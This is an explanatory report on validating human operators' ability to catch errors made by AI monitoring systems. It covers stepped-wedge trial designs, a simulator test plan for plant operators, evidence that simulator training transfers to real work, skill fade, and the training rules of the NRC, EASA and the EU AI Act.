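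Wang and Baiocchi propose a "stepped double wedge" trial to measure all three effects. Some people always have the AI, some never do, some gain it at staggered dates, and the rest lose it at staggered dates. From the second date on, the trial includes people in all four situations. A trial with five dates needs ten groups: one always with the AI, one always without it, four that gain it and four that lose it.

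Many trials instead randomly choose whether to show the advice in each case. If they show it half the time, everyone gets about half the normal exposure, and the results can't separate the three effects without further assumptions. But in simulations of growing automation bias, the stepped design needed at least about 175 decision-makers to estimate the overall effect more accurately than the case-by-case design when past use had a strong influence, and about 3,700 when the influence was weak.

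Wang and Baiocchi developed the design with mathematics and simulations, so it still needs a trial in practice. They assume that the algorithm stays the same, gives a single recommendation each time, and advises people who don't influence one another. Language models don't fit the first two assumptions, and operators who share a control room don't fit the third. When people do influence one another, Wang and Baiocchi suggest assigning whole sites to each schedule.

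If the AI is right 95% of the time, operators with growing automation bias may become more accurate on average because they agree with it more often. A trial that measured only average accuracy would then record the bias as an improvement. The trial therefore also has to measure habituation on cases where the AI is wrong, using different operators at each date.

### A plan for the running example

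Suppose a company has ten plants like the one in the running example, each with 20 operators. It wants to know whether the operators can prevent damage when the AI misses or misdiagnoses a fault during an alarm flood.

The company introduces the AI at five randomly chosen plants a year before the test and at the other five a month before. All the operators receive the same training, which includes injected errors, so the test measures their response to the first error since training. A team that did not help design the AI or its displays runs the test.

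Each operator has one four-hour simulator session, most of it routine work. The AI gives one false alarm and one correct alert, and then nothing happens for an hour. Next comes an alarm flood from another unit, and two minutes later a pump bearing fails and cooling water flow starts to fall. For half of the operators, chosen at random, the AI raises no alert. For the rest, it misdiagnoses the fault as a stuck valve.

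All the gauges read correctly. Damage will occur after eight minutes, and starting the standby pump takes four minutes. Later in the session, the AI gives another correct alert to test whether its earlier error has made operators dismiss good advice.

A pilot study with other operators, working without the AI, checks whether the gauges give them enough information to find the fault in time. If they can't find it, the plant needs to improve the display before running the validation. The pilot study also sets how much heart rate and stress ratings must rise. During the real sessions, operators give a one-word stress rating at regular intervals, including once in the two minutes before the bearing fails.

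The company has 100 operators for each fault but counts only the first 93 valid sessions. The other seven are in reserve in case a simulator crashes or someone is ill. The team fixes these limits before the first session:

| Failure | Limit for passing | True rate if the pair passes, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Damage after the AI's miss | 1 of 93 | Below 5% |
| Damage after the wrong diagnosis | 1 of 93 | Below 5% |
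| No timely response to a correct alert | 0 of 372 | Below 0.8–1.6% |
| Shutting down healthy equipment after the false alarm | 4 of 186 | Below 5% |

The third row has a range because each operator responds to two correct alerts. The limit is 0.8% if the two responses are independent and 1.6% if they always match. Time to detect, situation awareness and workload help explain the results but don't determine them.

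Suppose that, besides its one miss in ten years, the AI misdiagnoses about one event in ten years and handles the other 1.8 events a year correctly. If every failure rate were at its limit, using 0.8% for correct alerts, damage would occur about once in 40 years at each operator's post. About 60% of that risk would come from operators not responding to correct alerts, because correct alerts are much more common than AI errors, so a validation that tested only AI errors would leave out the largest part of the risk.

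The company can also compare operators who have used the AI for a year with those who have used it for a month. With 93 in each group, the comparison would probably detect a rise in damage from 5% to 18%, but not a much smaller one. If operators at the same plant tend to behave alike, the rise would have to be even larger to be detected. The comparison is mainly useful for explaining a poor result. If most of the failures are at the plants that have had the AI for a year, refresher training is a better remedy than a new display.

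The sessions would take 744 simulator hours, compared with 21 to 42 for the seven scenarios run with three crews in South Korea. The operator and the AI may well fail the validation. If these operators did no better than the Berlin students who had experienced misses in training, about 17 of 93 would let the damage happen. The company would then know that it can't depend on people to catch what the AI misses. It could add an ordinary low-flow alarm that works without the AI, but it would have to validate the new arrangement with operators from elsewhere, or wait until its own operators have worked for another long period without an AI error.

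The result also applies only to the AI version tested. After each update, engineers should rerun the AI on the same recorded events and compare its errors with those of the previous version. An update that improves average performance but makes the AI miss a kind of fault it used to catch may call for another test with operators.

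## Whether simulator results carry over to real work, and what the rules require

A company could pass the validation just described and still not know how its operators will behave in the real plants. For that, it needs evidence of transfer, which means that what people learn in a simulator carries over to real work. Transfer depends partly on fidelity, or how closely the simulator matches the real task.

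### Three kinds of fidelity

Wilkinson and Corbett (2016), in *The use of simulators for on and off-shore training*, distinguish three kinds of simulator fidelity. Physical fidelity is how closely the layout and equipment match the real ones. Functional fidelity is how closely the simulated system behaves like the real one. Psychological fidelity is how well the simulator reproduces the task and how real that task seems to the trainee.

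A simulator can closely resemble the real equipment but reproduce the operator's task poorly, or the reverse. Boeing's test of the 737 MAX software left out the effects of the bad sensor reading, so even a perfect replica of the cockpit would have given pilots a much easier problem than the real one. A laptop that shows a flow gauge, an AI alert panel and a shift log could reproduce most of what an operator has to do to notice a problem the AI missed. Wilkinson and Corbett argue that a mock-up made of cardboard and string may work better than a full replica if the task feels real to the trainees.

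Medical research supports using simple simulators. In 2012, Geoff Norman and two colleagues reviewed 24 studies that compared elaborate simulators with simple ones for teaching heart sounds, manual skills and crisis management. Both kinds were better than no practice, but the elaborate ones typically had an advantage of only 1–2%. Expensive simulators also tend to be scarce, so trainees get fewer hours on them.

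A simulator's realistic look and sound matter more when they give operators information. If operators at a plant recognize a failing bearing by its sound, a silent simulator removes one of their best ways to avoid a wrong diagnosis.

An AI monitoring system may behave differently in a simulator than in the real plant, which would reduce the simulator's functional fidelity. Engineers train the detector on plant records, which contain noise and small faults, and a simulator's readings may be much cleaner. The detector could then raise more or fewer alarms than it does in the plant, and trainees would get used to behavior they will not see on the job. Before using a live AI in a simulator, engineers should check that its false-alarm rate there is close to its rate in the plant.

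Realistic scenarios also matter, but Wilkinson and Corbett note that many companies don't record their near misses well enough to build scenarios from them. Instructors who rely on their own experience instead may drill trainees into a fixed set of responses.

### Evidence of transfer

Aviation has the clearest measurements because student pilots have to pass a real flight test. In 1973, Povenmire and Roscoe gave groups of students different amounts of simulator practice and recorded how many hours in an aircraft each group then needed to pass. The standard measure is the transfer effectiveness ratio:

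ratio = (flight hours needed without the simulator − flight hours needed with it) / simulator hours

| Simulator hours | Average flight hours needed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45.4 | – |
| 3 | 40.3 | 1.70 |
| 7 | 38.6 | 0.97 |
| 11 | 37.9 | 0.68 |

The first three hours in the simulator saved more than five hours of flying, while the last four saved only 42 minutes. A 1992 meta-analysis by Robert Hays and colleagues found 26 usable experiments. In the experiments on jets, pilots who trained in both a simulator and an aircraft consistently did better than those who trained only in an aircraft. But the pilots were mostly learning ordinary flying, not how to handle emergencies.

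Surgeons have similar evidence from a small randomized trial that Neal Seymour and colleagues published in 2002. Sixteen trainees, half of whom had practiced on a simulator, removed gallbladders from real patients. The simulator group dissected the gallbladder 29% faster and averaged 1.2 errors per operation, compared with 7.4 for the others.

The best evidence on whether simulator training carries over to a real emergency comes from childbirth. In shoulder dystocia, the baby's shoulder gets stuck after the head is born, and staff have a few minutes to free it without injuring the baby. In 2000, Southmead Hospital in Bristol, England, introduced compulsory practice on a mannequin. Tim Draycott and colleagues compared the four years before the training with four years after. Shoulder dystocia occurred in about 2% of births in both periods, but the share of these babies who were injured fell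 from 9.3% (30 of 324) to 2.3% (6 of 262). Staff used the recommended first maneuver in 29% of cases before the training and 87% after.

This was a before-and-after comparison, so other improvements at the hospital may have contributed. But staff behavior changed so much that the training is a likely cause. The study is about as close as anyone has come to showing that practice with a simulated emergency prevents harm in real ones. However, this emergency is fairly easy to recognize because the baby visibly stops moving, so the study provides little evidence about an operator whose screen looks normal.

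A study of cardiac arrest teams provides weaker support because it did not randomly assign doctors to simulator or traditional training. Diane Wayne and colleagues examined records of real resuscitations in a Chicago hospital and found that simulator-trained doctors followed 68% of the recommended steps, compared with 44% for traditionally trained doctors.

Nuclear power relies on simulators more than almost any other industry, yet its evidence that simulator training carries over to real work is less direct. NRC (1999) staff argued that trainees could gain part of their on-the-job experience in a simulator because it faithfully replicates the plant, and pointed to successful use since 1987. That argument is reasonable, but it doesn't rest on a comparison of how differently trained operators handle real events. It is also hard to check how accurately a simulator reproduces an accident. US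 federal regulations (eCFR) define performance testing as comparing the simulator with the plant's "actual or predicted" performance, and for most serious accidents, engineers have only the prediction.

### Why very rare events are different

Southmead could measure transfer because it had about 65 cases of shoulder dystocia a year. An AI miss is far rarer for any one operator, but a company with 200 operators, like the one in the running example, would still have about 20 a year. If it trained half of its operators, and training cut their failure rate from 80% to 18% as in the Berlin experiment, the difference between the two groups should show up within about a year.

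Smaller benefits would be practically impossible to measure. Detecting a fall in the failure rate from 10% to 5% requires about 430 misses in each group, which would take 43 years to accumulate. Each operator has only one first miss, so 200 operators could supply at most 200 first misses, and only if someone discovered every miss, including those that did no damage. A company that believed in the training would also be reluctant to withhold it from half its staff.

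Real events can still expose a badly wrong estimate. Suppose the estimate from the simulator is that 5% of operators will overlook a miss, but operators overlook five of the first 20 real ones. If the estimate were right, a result that bad would happen only about once in 400 times. The company would have learned, without a control group, that its simulator was too easy.

### What a simulator leaves out

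Trainees know that a simulated explosion can't kill anyone. Shutting down a simulated plant also has no consequences, while an operator who shuts down a real one may cost the company a day's production and have to explain why. This could make trainees too willing to act in a simulator, so they would miss fewer failures there and their reluctance to act at work would be hidden.

A simulator can't reproduce months of uneventful work. An hour without alerts is a long time in a training schedule, but it doesn't build the trust that operators develop over years of the system being right not to alert them. Trainees also know that something will probably go wrong, because simulator sessions are held to practise handling failures.

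This evidence suggests that people usually perform better in simulators than at work. The radiologists in the mammogram study missed far more cancers in the clinic than in the laboratory, and airport screeners did better on projected threats than in covert tests. People could sometimes perform worse in a simulator, since it may lack the vibration or smell that would have alerted them to a problem.

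Researchers who study driving simulators distinguish absolute validity, where the simulator gives the same numbers as the road, from relative validity, where it only ranks conditions in the same order. Relative validity is much easier to achieve. If operators trained with misses do better in the simulator than operators who only heard a warning, they will probably do better at work too, even if both groups do worse there. A limit such as "below 5%" requires absolute validity, which nobody has shown for rare AI errors. The company should therefore treat 5% as an optimistic estimate of the real failure rate, and keep an independent alarm if 15% would be unacceptable.

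### How fast skills fade

A 1998 meta-analysis by Winfred Arthur and colleagues combined 53 studies of people who stopped practicing a skill. The loss of skill was negligible right after training and reached 1.4 standard deviations after more than a year, which would put an average person at about the eighth percentile of the original group. Skill at mental tasks faded faster than skill at physical ones.

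Pilots show the same pattern. In 2014, Steve Casner and colleagues had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots' hand flying had held up fairly well despite little practice, but they had more trouble recognizing failed instruments and keeping track of their position without a map display. An operator needs these cognitive skills to catch an AI's error, and a drill in starting the standby pump won't maintain them.

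Short, frequent practice seems to work best for emergency skills. In a randomized trial published in 2019, Anderson and colleagues had hospital nurses practice cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR) in brief sessions at different intervals. After a year, 58% of those who practiced monthly performed excellent CPR, compared with 26% of those who practiced every three months, 21% every six months and 15% every twelve months.

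CPR is mostly a physical skill, and the habit of checking an AI might last longer or fade sooner. The longest delay in the experiments on AI-like aids was a week. A rough calculation shows how much depends on the answer. Suppose training raises the chance of catching a miss from 20% to 82%, as in the Berlin experiment, and half of the gain disappears every six months. After t months, the chance is

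20% + 62% × 0.5^(t/6)

| Time between sessions | Chance just before retraining | Average chance |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 64% | 72% |
| 6 months | 51% | 65% |
| 12 months | 36% | 54% |
| 24 months | 24% | 41% |

The six-month figure is a guess. A plant could measure how fast the skill fades by testing different operators with an unannounced miss at three, six and twelve months after training. If it does fade this fast, annual training on a large simulator makes less sense than half an hour every few months on something simpler. Wilkinson and Corbett point out that operators can use simulations on ordinary computers at the plant during quiet parts of a shift.

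An update to the AI may make operators' training out of date, even if they remember it perfectly. Suppose the old version missed five of 100 recorded faults and the new one also misses five, but only two are the same. The accuracy figure hasn't changed, but three of the misses are new to the operators. The Berlin experiments suggest that practice with one kind of AI error does little to prepare people for another.

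Retraining after an update should therefore depend on what changed rather than on a fixed schedule. If the new version makes the same errors less often, a short briefing on the new error rates is probably enough. If it makes new kinds of error, operators should face at least one in a simulator before the new version goes live. Operators need separate practice with any new function, such as recommending a remedy where the AI used to give only an alert.

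### US rules for nuclear simulators

None of the rules described below explicitly requires operators to practice with AI failures. The US nuclear rules come closest, since they have long required practice with failures of older automation.

The main rule on simulators is section 55.46 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations. According to eCFR's *Simulation facilities*, which was current to July 2026, a simulator that represents a particular plant must respond to the operator as that plant would in normal operation, upsets and accidents. The company must test the simulator's performance throughout its life, correct discrepancies and tell the NRC about test failures it hasn't yet corrected. If applicants for an operator's license use the simulator to practice controlling the reactor, its models must match the plant's most recent load of fuel.

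The fuel requirement would be a good model for an AI requirement. Fuel changes how a reactor behaves, so trainees have to practice with the current load. A new version of an AI changes how the control room behaves, so the equivalent rule would require trainees to practice with the version the plant is running.

A separate section of the regulations, 55.59, lists 27 maneuvers and events for licensed operators to practice, some every year and others every two years. They include failed nuclear instruments and malfunctions of automatic controls that affect the reactor's power. An instructor could add a misleading AI to either exercise. But an AI that only gives advice doesn't control anything, so a plant could complete the whole list without showing operators a wrong diagnosis from an AI.

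ANSI's *Nuclear Power Plant Simulators for Use in Operator Training and Examination* (2018), the industry standard known as ANSI/ANS-3.5, specifies what a simulator must be able to do but sets no criteria for using it in training. The standards body reaffirmed it in 2024. In April 2026, NRC's *Draft Regulatory Guide* (2026) proposed to endorse this edition as an acceptable way to meet the rules, though companies would generally be free to meet them another way.

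These requirements may change soon. According to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026), the NRC is rewriting many of its regulations at once. The final rule on reactor licensing and safety oversight is due in February 2027, and several others are due by the end of March.

### AI in nuclear training simulators

AI is coming to these simulators, so far mainly to help instructors. Halldale's *AI Comes to Nuclear Plant Operator Simulators* reported in October 2026 that the AI company Nuclearn and the simulator maker GSE Solutions plan to work together. Instructors would describe a scenario in plain language, and the software would build it and then automatically summarize how the trainees did. Nuclearn also plans to use simulator data to develop AI that supports operators' decisions.

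This announcement by two companies describes products they intend to build and contains no test results. The NRC's April notice about its draft simulator guide doesn't mention AI. Still, if a plant installed such an aid in its control room, the simulator would presumably have to include it, because the regulations define a plant's simulator by the systems that operators use there. Operators could then practice handling the aid's failures, but the training department would decide whether they did.

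If the AI and the operators both learn from the same simulator, both may be unprepared for a fault that the simulator's programmers didn't anticipate. The operators would then be least useful as a check on the AI when it is wrong.

### Recurrent checks for airline pilots

Airline pilots return to the simulator more often than people in almost any other job. Under the standard European rules, pilots must pass a proficiency check every six months, and their recurrent training must cover the major failures of the aircraft's systems over three years. In the United States, captains normally have a check or a simulator training session every six months, and other pilots have them less often. Airlines in both places can follow approved alternatives with different schedules.

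US rules also require pilots to practice flying by hand without reliable airspeed readings. This is a useful precedent for AI training because a false airspeed reading can mislead the automation and the pilot at the same time. But it isn't practice with a learned system that gives confident but wrong advice.

### Proposals from the European aviation regulator

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has gone further than most regulators in describing how people should work with AI. Its 2024 concept paper asks organizations to adapt their training and syllabuses to "the specificities of AI" and to identify the competencies users need. The training provisions don't mention practicing how to handle AI failures.

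The same paper addresses failures through system design. It recommends that the system diagnose its own failure, tell the user what went wrong and propose a solution. The system should even recognize when it is running but producing inappropriate output. Self-diagnosis would help with a crashed server or a broken sensor, but it can't fully solve the problem of missed events, because an AI that detected its own miss would have raised the alert. Operators most need to practice handling the errors that these self-checks don't catch.

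EASA (2026) told Asian and Pacific regulators in September that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough. It suggested asking applicants how they will train people and whether the expected human role is realistic in abnormal conditions. To check the second point, a regulator could ask for a simulator test like the one in the running example, but the paper doesn't prescribe one.

EASA is still developing its AI rules and guidance. It published a formal proposal for AI rules in November 2025, and a second proposal will connect them to existing aviation regulations, according to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*. A further edition of the concept paper was open for comment until August 12, 2026 (EASA, 2026).

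One of the proposals would make it easier to keep training current. EASA told Halldale that certified systems would not be allowed to keep learning in service, so developers would have to introduce each new version through a controlled and documented change. Each change would be a natural time to decide who needs retraining. If a model changed a little every night, nobody would know which version the operators had trained on.

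### The EU AI Act

The AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, sets rules for human oversight of high-risk systems. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand a system's limits, notice when it malfunctions, remain aware of automation bias, override the system and stop it. Article 26 requires deployers, the organizations that use the systems, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to monitor how the systems perform.

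Neither article applies yet. According to the law firm Cooley, an amendment that took effect on July 27, 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems. National Law Review reports that the date moved from August 2026 to December 2, 2027, for uses that the Act lists separately, including critical infrastructure. For AI built into products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices, the date is now August 2, 2028. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are generally exempt until their design changes significantly, so an AI that a hospital buys in 2027 could be exempt for years.

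The law doesn't cover every AI monitoring system. Its infrastructure category includes safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity, but doesn't list chemical plants. Aviation is largely separate because the Act leaves the detailed requirements to EASA's rules.

Article 26 comes closest to requiring practice with AI failures, but it doesn't specify what the training must contain. A hospital could give its nurses an hour's lecture on automation bias and reasonably claim to have trained them. But a warning alone did not stop most of the Berlin students from overlooking a first miss.

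These duties can be read more strictly. The EU's data protection supervisor, EDPS (2025), counts human oversight as effective only if it has a "tangible, positive impact on outcomes", for example by preventing harm. It also calls for adequate training and warns organizations not to use oversight to make operators answer for the system's failures. This guidance is not law, but a hospital that adopted the definition would have to show that its nurses catch some of the AI's errors. Real errors may be too few to measure this, so the hospital would probably have to inject artificial ones.
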